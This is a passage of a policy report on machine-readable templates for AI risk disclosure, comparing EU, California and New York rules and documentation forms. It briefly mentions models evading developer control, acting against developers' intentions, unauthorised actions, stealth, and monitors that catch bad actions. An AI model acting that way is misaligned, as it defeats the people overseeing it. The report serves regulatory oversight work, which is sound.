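# Structured and machine-readable templates for reporting AI risk

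## What is a machine-readable risk report, and what would it be for?

A machine-readable risk report describes the dangers of an AI model in a format that lets software find each value and identify what it refers to without interpreting prose. The companies that build the most capable models report on catastrophic risk mostly in prose and under headings they choose themselves. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is more dangerous than another company's, or than the same company's previous one, has to compare the reports and work out which passages mean the same thing.

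These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. California's SB 53, which the legislation database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term more precisely. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. For harm to count as "catastrophic" under the act, the model must contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also do so in one of the ways the act lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

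Comparable reports would help a government agency with a handful of specialists decide which model to examine first and judge whether the danger is rising. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that policymakers mostly don't know what AI models can do, though the developers do. If a developer reported a new cyber or biological capability, national security experts could propose further tests or new rules. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary because not all developers report consistently.

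### What counts as a risk estimate

A risk estimate is a stated probability, with its uncertainty, that a defined harm will occur within a defined period and under defined conditions. This is narrower than ordinary usage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. Here, severity is part of the harm's definition ("more than 50 people"), and the estimate gives the probability of the harm so defined.

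Testing what a model can do is not enough to estimate risk. A model may do very well on a hacking test, but the chance of a billion-dollar attack still depends on who can use the model, what they want and which safeguards stand in their way. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that capability tests, which developers chiefly rely on, cannot express risk on their own.

Developers can state a risk estimate in words, on a scale or in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts all three, from a label such as "moderate" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Numbers are easier to compare and add up, but they can also hide uncertainty and make an estimate look more precise than it is.

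Accountants face the same problem when they estimate a price that nobody can observe. The IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, accepts that nobody can show whether such an estimate is accurate. The estimate can still be faithful if the company labels it as an estimate, explains the process and its limits, and applies the process without error. That standard also seems fair for estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

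Reports on AI risk now commonly describe the level of risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The company named the model and excluded cases in which people who intend harm play the central role, but the phrase itself includes no number or time period.

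### From a sentence to a record

Take an invented sentence, vaguer than Anthropic's, of a kind that could stand in any safety report: "We judge the risk of serious misuse to be low." To turn it into a record, somebody first has to write a disclosure template, a document with a fixed list of items that every reporter fills in. Each item is a field, with a name, a definition and a permitted kind of answer. The sentence might come out like this (every entry is made up, and a real template would need more fields):

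| Field | Permitted answer | Entry | What the sentence left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier | Model A, release 2.1 | Which model, and in which state? |
| Harm | A code from a list | CY-3: cyberattack causing over $1 billion of damage | Misuse for what, and how serious? |
| User | A code from a list | No specialist training | Misuse by an amateur or by an expert? |
| Period | Whole number of months | 12 | By when? |
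| Safeguards | A code from a list | All active | With filters and refusals working, or after someone has got round them? |
| Baseline | A code from a list | Added risk, compared with having no AI | The total risk, or the model's share of it? |
| Probability | Two numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | How low is "low", and how sure is the developer? |

Whoever fills in the right-hand side of such a form must make decisions that the developer could skip in prose. People who agreed on the sentence may disagree about the entries.

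Four of the fields take their answers from a code list, a closed list of permitted answers, each with a published definition. The code "CY-3", for example, has only its published meaning. A code list could also give the word "low" a fixed meaning, such as a probability below 1% over twelve months. Code lists make answers easy to sort, but they lose detail. Two developers could both enter "low" when one estimates 0.9% and the other 0.01%, a ninetyfold difference.

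The schema behind the form formally specifies which fields a record has, which are mandatory and what values each accepts. Software can then check records against it automatically. A validation rule is one such check, for instance that the period is present or that the lower probability does not exceed the upper one. A record with a probability of 1.4 would fail before any official sees it.

European financial law already works this way. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2859* (2023) sets up a single access point for company and market information, which must open by July 2027. The bodies that collect the information must run automated checks on the file format, the metadata and, where the law requires one, the electronic seal, and they must reject any submission that fails. The company remains responsible for the accuracy of what it submits.

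That division of labour would carry over to AI, because no validation rule can establish that 0.001 is the right number, so somebody has to look at the evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence in another Anthropic report, from February 2026, which rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating, although "very low" would have passed any check of the report's format.

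Sometimes the standard fields do not fit. Suppose the developer sells Model A with weaker filters to vetted security firms. Neither "all active" nor "none active" is then true for every customer. The developer could add a field, called an extension, for the share of customers with reduced safeguards. The regulator would learn something true and useful about Model A, but could not compare it with anything in a competitor's record.

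One way to limit the damage is to let groups of reporters share their additions. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lets any interested party write a "profile" that adapts its template to a sector or a level of risk. A profile can add fields and make optional ones mandatory, but it cannot contradict the template.

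### Three degrees of structure

Templates differ in how much of all this they pin down, and it helps to separate three degrees.

The loosest form is a set of fixed headings over free text. The same draft by Amironesei and Dunietz has a field called "Risk and Impact Analyses" for analyses of a model's known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts, with the evidence. A reporter may fill a field with any mix of text, structured values, references and subfields, so one developer could write three paragraphs, another could insert a table of probabilities, and both would conform. The headings help readers find the relevant section sooner, but readers still have to interpret its contents.

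A document with typed fields is stricter, since each field takes one kind of answer, such as a number of months, a code, or a probability. The table above, printed as a PDF, would be an example. An official can compare two of these forms row by row. But five developers with three releases each produce fifteen forms, and someone has to copy the values into a spreadsheet before anyone can sort or plot them.

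Validated data stores the same values in a file that software can read directly. The schema defines a label for each value, as in `"period_months": 12`. A program can load the fifteen files, reject the malformed ones and list every estimate for harm CY-3 by date.

A document can be digital and follow a standard form exactly without being machine-readable. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1024* (2019), on the re-use of public-sector information, a file does not count as machine-readable if software cannot easily extract the data from it. The EU regulation on the single access point has a separate category, "data extractable format", for open and widely used formats that people can read and machines can extract data from.

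A machine-readable risk report must preserve what its values mean as well as let a computer extract them. A US government *Glossary* of data terms requires that a computer can process the data without human intervention and that no meaning is lost. The Data Foundation, a US non-profit, likewise distinguishes between the technical problem of getting a message from sender to receiver and the semantic problem of how precisely the message conveys what the sender meant. A file that holds the value 0.01 under the label "risk" solves only the technical problem.

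One file can also mix degrees of structure. When information is hard to structure fully, Amironesei and Dunietz let a machine-readable file attach free text to a broad field such as "evaluation results". Software can then find the passage, but not any estimate inside it.

A language model can now read the PDF and fill in the table, which weakens the case for structured files as a way to save clerical work. But if the developer never stated a period, neither a person nor a model can recover it from the PDF.

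### Two kinds of comparison

Risk figures are comparable when a difference between two of them reflects a difference in the thing reported, rather than in how each reporter measured or defined it. The IFRS Foundation wants company accounts to support comparison with other companies and with the same company at another date. It also warns that comparability is not uniformity, because like things must look alike and different things must look different. That warning applies to any template, since a form that puts unlike estimates into identical boxes makes them less comparable than they were in prose, where the difference was at least visible.

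AI companies publish long documents called system cards with their models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that the sections, metrics and risk taxonomies in these cards differ so much between companies that customers can hardly compare them. A common layout would standardize the sections but would not resolve differences in what the figures mean.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes two of these. Most companies' safety frameworks compare a new model's danger with that of existing AI rather than with what people could do without AI, so the added risk can look small while the total grows. The thresholds also often leave unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert.

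Identical entries can also cover different time periods. Suppose two developers each enter a probability of 1%, but one means per month and the other means per year. If the monthly chance stays constant and the months are independent, 1% a month is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4% a year, roughly eleven times the other developer's risk.

Developers may also have few numbers to enter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on many criteria, including whether they set quantitative thresholds for the indicators they use to track each risk. No company scored above 25%.

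Definitions are likely to hold steadier between successive releases of one developer's models, but several things change at once: the model, its safeguards, the tests, and what the company has learned since the last report. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and it also had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best released one. The two ratings show that the assessed risk rose, but not by how much, or how much of the rise came from new models and how much from new knowledge about old ones.

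A common layout does not show why a risk estimate changed. A record would also have to identify at least the model version, meaning one identifiable state of the model, and separately the report version, because a developer may revise its estimate for a model that has not changed.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard template for reporting AI test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when the score measures only how fully they filled in the documentation.

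Company accounts and applications to license new drugs have already been standardised in this way, the accounts in a data format called XBRL. Much of what they report is money that has been counted or results that have been measured, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe often have no historical data behind them. It is an open question whether a template with fixed fields, shared definitions and version tracking would still let a regulator compare risk estimates across developers and across successive releases of a model.

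## What must developers report about risk today, and why do the figures not line up?

The largest AI developers now have to report on catastrophic risk, but no rule in force sets a format for their reports. The European Union comes closest, since companies that follow its code of practice must estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. California requires only summaries of the assessments that developers make under their own rules, and New York will require much the same from January 2027.

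### The European code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks that come with such models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with systemic risk.

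*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.4). They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another "adequate" format. A score is a single label, such as "moderate". A matrix pairs an entry for probability with one for severity, in words or in ranges of numbers. A probability distribution gives the chance of each amount of harm, so a reader could look up the chance of more than 50 deaths or of more than 5,000.

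An official can convert a distribution into a matrix cell, and a cell into a score, but cannot reverse either conversion. To compare one company's distribution with another's "moderate", the official has to reduce the distribution to a label and needs to know what the second company meant by "moderate". Measure 3.4 does not define its example labels. It also sets no time period, so even an entry such as "1–2%" and "€1–5 billion" (invented figures) could refer to one year or to the whole time the model is in use.

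Signatories also don't have to base the decision to release a model on these estimates. Under Measure 4.1, each company normally defines its own tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests understate the model's abilities. A company could estimate a risk at 0.5% and release the model because the model fell short of a capability tier. Readers would then learn little from the decision about how much risk the company tolerates.

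The estimates go into a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's design and abilities, how the company developed it, how people use it, and how the versions on the market differ in their risks and safeguards. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.3 covers the evidence, including the risk estimates, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

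Measure 7.3 also requires the company to compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. A regulator could then see how far a reassuring estimate depends on the safeguards holding. But the code fixes no fields, units or order, so two compliant reports could have no comparable figures. A company may even cover several models in one report if readers could not understand the risk work on one model without the others.

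Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith, they can take up to 15 more business days, provided they send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for release, but not the test results or the estimates. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results and estimates. Signatories must update the report if the justification weakens (Measure 7.6). They have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

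### California and New York

California's SB 53, in AGORA's text, defines the harm more precisely than the EU code does. It sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and largely the same wording. A template could adopt that definition unchanged.

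Both laws refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk, but neither specifies how likely a risk must be to count as material. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new model, they must summarise the assessments they made under that framework, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The two states define catastrophe the same way, but each company decides how to measure how close its models are to causing one, and may put its summary anywhere in a longer document such as a system card.

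Smaller frontier developers have to report less than larger ones. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments to SB 53 that simplified the disclosure requirements and made the transparency report less stringent for companies below the revenue threshold. Their report must include facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include a risk assessment.

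New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in whatever form the office prescribes. The act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for this statement, but lets the office require more. New York therefore has a clear legal route to a template for reporting risk.

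| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Harm to assess | Risks that each signatory identifies, plus a set that the code specifies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California |
| Form of the answer | Score, matrix, distribution or other | Summary of the developer's assessment | Summary of the developer's assessment |
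| Report on a new model | By the time it goes on the market | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Risk from internal use | Model Report describes how the company uses the model | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Summary every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to |
| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

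### A common standard for internal use

Companies often use a model internally well before they release it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes one reporting standard for this period that would suit California, New York and the EU. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, acknowledges that the EU rules apply less clearly to internal use than the two state laws do.

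The standard covers two threats, a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each, the developer presents evidence on whether the model or person could do harm (means), would choose to (motive) and would get the chance (opportunity). Some of this evidence would fit easily into template fields. The developer could report the share of software tasks in its own codebase that the model can solve, as evidence of the model's means. It could report what fraction of known bad actions its monitoring system catches and how often the system raises false alarms, as evidence of opportunity. For the insider threat, it could report how many people have access to versions of the model with weaker safety filters.

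To decide when to report, developers would first ask whether the system is riskier than anything they have released. If it is, they would check whether their previous safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) still holds. If it no longer holds, they would send an update within 14 days. If it still holds, they would report once three months have passed since the last report. They would put details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit those details.

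Delaney and colleagues also want developers to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. Those explanations would matter a great deal in a template, where an empty field could mean that a test was irrelevant, that nobody ran it, or that the developer withheld an embarrassing result.

They argue that a reporting template would allow comparison between companies, and they encourage regulators or industry groups to produce one. Their own standard is a list of recommended evidence, not a form, and developers need not supply every item. The standard would make evidence on internal use easier to compare, but it does not require developers to conclude with a probability.

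The standard could also lead developers to depart from the legal definition of risk. A developer following the standard argues that internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with publicly available AI systems and other tools. SB 53 excludes risk from information only if people can already get it from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose AI model the act covers). If the only other source of some dangerous instructions is a rival's chatbot, the added risk under the standard might be close to zero, but SB 53's exclusion would not apply.

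Definitions of the threat also differ. Delaney and colleagues exclude failures that occur because a model isn't good enough at a task. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined the threat to include both models that pursue dangerous goals and "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Two companies reporting "misbehaviour" in the same model could therefore count different events.

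### What the companies conclude

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 divides its chapter on new chemical and biological weapons into sections on the threat, the models, the safeguards, the overall risk and what comes next. Headings over free text are the loosest degree of structure, and other developers use different headings.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reached a conclusion relevant to the risk that a model does great damage through actions nobody authorised, such as breaking into computer systems. Anthropic adopted a "low" rating for misalignment in August. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised model actions. It then concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

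| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm defined | "Catastrophic harm" from misalignment | "Severe harm", including from cyber misuse and unauthorised model actions |
| Models covered | The company's models | One model |
| Period ahead | None in the rating | None in the conclusion |
| Safeguards assumed | None named in the rating | The strengthened protections |
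| Form of answer | A word on a scale | A judgement that the safeguards are good enough for release |

A regulator who trusted both companies completely still could not tell from these answers which was running the greater risk. OpenAI's conclusion includes the risk of people misusing the model, whereas Anthropic's rating concerns misalignment. OpenAI gave no figure; if it had, the figure would cover more kinds of event and might be higher for that reason alone. But Anthropic's rating covers several models, and each adds to the total.

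The answers also differ in kind, because Anthropic's "low" places a risk within a band and OpenAI's "sufficiently" places it below a limit. Neither word gives the numbers, and publishing them might not be enough to show which company's risk is larger. If "low" meant between 0.1% and 1% a year and OpenAI's limit were 0.5% a year, for example, Anthropic's risk could be anywhere in that band and OpenAI's anywhere up to 0.5%, so either could be larger.

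Anthropic attributes the change in its rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A one-word rating can go up because the danger looks greater or because the company has become less sure, and readers cannot tell which. They could if the company reported a best estimate and a range in separate fields. In an invented example, the estimate might stay at 0.2% while its range widened from 0.1–0.3% to 0.05–1%.

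OpenAI's conclusion depends on safeguards working in practice for everyone who uses the model. A disclosure about a different risk shows that this assumption can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, an entry of "all safeguards active" could have been accurate for ordinary customers but not for contractors.

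The companies' statements about hacking ability can't be compared directly either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports. OpenAI measures Astra against a written threshold, while Anthropic compares its models with its own earlier ones, so Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would count as "Critical" at OpenAI.

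Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a different test: whether a model has reached a "critical capability level". Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a framework with four areas of severe risk (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation) and an "exploratory" approach to misalignment. In July 2026 Google DeepMind vice president Helen King said the company had not yet reached the critical capability threshold, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

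"Not reached" describes a model's ability, which is only part of its risk. A model just below the threshold with weak safeguards could be more dangerous than one just above it with strong safeguards. Google DeepMind has since made its scale finer by adding "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level (*Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). For misalignment, the *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), which also measures ability.

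Even the same word can describe different things. Axios reported that Google's framework treats giving vetted researchers and governments access to a model as a "low-risk" restricted release. "Low" there describes a way of releasing a model, while in Anthropic's rating it describes the chance of a catastrophe.

### How uneven disclosure is

Organisations can answer the same questions in ways that are hard to compare. The G7 countries back a voluntary framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, through which organisations disclose how they reduce the risks of advanced AI. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of reports for the Brookings Institution. They found that the framework's flexibility let a diverse group of organisations take part but also limited comparison between them.

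Outsiders can also score every company against one list. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton do this in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models after release. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, which averaged 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The index measures openness in general, so a high score does not mean a company's models are safe or its risk estimates are good.

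The gap between 95 and 14 is too wide to be an accident of scoring, since one team applied the same list to every company. The evidence was less uniform, because the team had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Midjourney. Only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Scores are harder to compare over time. The average fell by 17 points in a year, while Meta's score fell by 29 and Mistral's by 37. But Stanford CRFM had also changed the indicators, made several of them more demanding, and changed the list of companies. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which implies that the other nine averaged about 50. The drop therefore reflects changes in disclosure, scoring and the companies included, and the averages alone do not show how much each contributed.

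The 2025 scores also show that some companies leave out information much simpler than a risk estimate. Six of the 13, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on the indicators for basic facts about the model, such as its size, architecture and input types.

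## What does the EU's model documentation form ask for?

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers the kind of basic facts that those six companies did not publish. It has no field for a risk estimate, because developers of models with systemic risk put their estimates in the Model Report. But it addresses problems that any template for risk figures would face, such as how to identify the model a number refers to and how precise the number has to be.

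The form comes with the Transparency chapter of the code of practice, which covers general-purpose models whether or not they pose a systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories must have documented everything on the form by the time a model goes on the market. They can use the form or a layout of their own. Most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

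### The fields

The form opens with the document's version number and the date of its last update. The provider then gives its legal name, a unique identifier for the model, the names of the public versions that the document covers, and the dates when the model was first released anywhere and first released in the EU. If the provider made the model by modifying an earlier one, it also names the earlier model.

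Providers give evidence of the model's authenticity in a separate field. For a model that customers download, this could be a hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, it could be the endpoint, the web address where customers reach it. Unlike a hash, an endpoint doesn't identify a specific version of the model, because the provider can put a different model behind the same address. When one form covers several versions, nothing in it shows which version a figure such as training energy describes.

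Tick-boxes record which kinds of input and output the model handles (text, images, audio, video) and where its data came from. The six source boxes are web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data that the provider made or commissioned, and data from other means. The form takes its definitions of these categories from the EU template for public summaries of training data, so a tick for "user data" should mean the same in both documents. The boxes show whether a provider used a source, but not how much of the data came from it.

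Each numeric field has a unit or a rule for choosing one, and most set a minimum precision. For example, providers report training energy in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures. The energy and compute fields accept a "measured or estimated" amount but have no box to show which it is and no room for a margin of error.

The rest is mostly free text. Fifteen fields have a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process. Together these come to about 3,000 words. In the "decision rationale" field, for instance, the provider has 200 words to explain its main design choices in training.

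### Different precision for different readers

Three columns beside the fields mark who may receive each answer. They stand for the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI systems in each member state, and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Only downstream providers get the description of the hardware needed to run the model, while the decision rationale goes only to the authorities. Some quantities have separate entries for different recipients:

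| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
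| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

If a model took 2.4 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train, the AI Office would see that number and a national authority would see only 10²⁵. The national authority would know roughly how much computation the training took, but could not use that figure to tell the model from a successor that took 3 × 10²⁵.

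The form has no rounding rule for orders of magnitude. A provider whose model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train could drop the leading digit and enter 10²⁵, or round to the nearest power of ten and enter 10²⁶. The reported figures for two models with identical training compute could therefore differ by a factor of ten.

The scheme has a gap because national authorities get the energy figure at full precision. Someone who knew roughly how efficient the chips were could use it to calculate a better figure for compute than the coarsened one the provider supplied.

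### Each provider chooses its own method

The form's entries for training compute, training energy and the compute needed to run the model come with a "measurement methodology" field, in which the provider describes how it arrived at the number. The AI Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, allows the Commission to set measurement methods that would make for "comparable and verifiable documentation". It would do this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that settles technical details. Until it does, the fields fill the gap by having each provider describe its own method.

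LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that, according to an internal note, the Commission had "de-prioritised" energy reporting, among other items. The Commission then consulted developers until mid-May 2026 for a study on measuring AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* described the work as preparation for a "possible" framework.

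Training compute shows how much the method can matter. A study for the Commission's research centre, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out two ways to estimate it, one from the model's parameters and one from the hardware, and discusses the need for standard methods. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters by the tokens and then by six:

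6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Now suppose the provider starts from the hardware instead. It ran 4,000 chips for 50 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed throughout, they would have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips never sustain full speed, so the provider has to state what share of it they reached. At 40% the total is 6.9 × 10²⁴, and at 30% it is 5.2 × 10²⁴.

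All these figures describe one training run. If two providers reported 5.2 and 6.9 for different models, the AI Office could not tell from the numbers whether the second had used more compute. The order of magnitude given to national authorities would be the same for both. In this instance, the order of magnitude is less misleading for comparing companies, because its precision is closer to what the methods can support. Two significant figures would make it easier to compare successive models from one company, as long as the company kept to one method.

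Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) do include an annex on training compute, but the form does not tie its compute field to it.

Figures for the compute needed to run a model are even harder to compare, because the provider also picks the task. The form suggests generating 100,000 tokens. A provider that generated 1,000 instead would report a figure about a hundred times lower for an identical model. A reader who knows both tasks from the methodology field can convert the figures to operations per token. The fields let readers see when numbers aren't comparable and sometimes correct for it, but don't make them comparable by themselves.

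### A typed form in a Word file

The form is mainly a document with typed fields, the middle of the three degrees of structure, but it also includes a lot of free text under headings. It is not validated data. In September 2026 the European Commission still offered the form as a Word document on its page about the code, and the page listed no revised form or data format.

A Word file also has no validation rules to catch contradictions, so a provider could enter 70 billion parameters for the AI Office and tick the range from 100 to 500 billion for everyone else.

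"N/A" would also cause problems for software because its meaning depends on the field. In the field for earlier models, it means that the model is not a modification of another one. In the energy field, it means that the provider cannot make an estimate because a supplier has not given it the necessary information. Under "intended uses", it means that listing them would be incompatible with the model's licence. A person can work out the meaning from the field, but a program that counted every "N/A" as a missing answer would be wrong about the field for earlier models.

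Regulators don't automatically receive any of the documentation. Downstream providers should receive the items meant for them without asking, but the AI Office has to send a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The AI Office therefore doesn't automatically have a table of every model's training compute, and to build one it would have to justify the request to each provider. Older entries should still exist, because the Transparency chapter requires signatories to keep previous versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

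The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers. A template for risk figures would fit better with the Model Report, which developers must send to the AI Office without being asked.

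### What companies do with a common template

Completed Model Documentation Forms are confidential, so outsiders can't check how well they work. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) is easier to assess because providers must publish the completed summaries. It has yes/no boxes for each type of source, free-text descriptions, and three size bands for each kind of data. For text, the bands are below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion (a ten-thousandfold range), and above 10 trillion.

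The public summary template is less precise still. A provider that trained on 15 trillion tokens would report 1.5 × 10¹³ to the AI Office and one significant figure to a national authority, while the public would see only "more than 10 trillion". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the broad ranges as a way to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised them for allowing too much ambiguity.

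The top band also no longer separates small recent models from frontier ones. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found the small open model SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some providers volunteer more detail. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the top band for its model Apertus 1.5 and added "17 trillion tokens" in a space meant for other units.

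Maynard collected the summaries into a dataset and found a single template published in five ways, including ordinary PDFs, PDFs with form fields and an interactive web page. Maynard had to extract the web page's answers from the application's source code. The Commission had announced in July 2025 that it aimed to provide the template as an online form, which would have prevented much of this. In May 2026 its page still offered PDF and Word files.

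In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the five summaries they could find in January 2026 on up to 242 points. Four scored between 82% and 93% for transparency, so small organisations could fill in the template well. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33%, although it followed the template only loosely and Microsoft had not labelled it as a public summary. Microsoft's answer on whether it had used public datasets was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which a validated yes/no field would have rejected. Blankvoort and colleagues said the template's narrative style caused much of the difficulty in assessing the summaries consistently, and recommended more structured questions and a central portal.

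By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 public summaries, plus 46 models that in the lab's preliminary view should have had one but still didn't. The lab's earlier review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Google had published single documents for broad families of models. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often differed in important ways. Providers can leave gaps in a mandatory template even when they face fines for non-compliance.

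### Reporting an incident in stages

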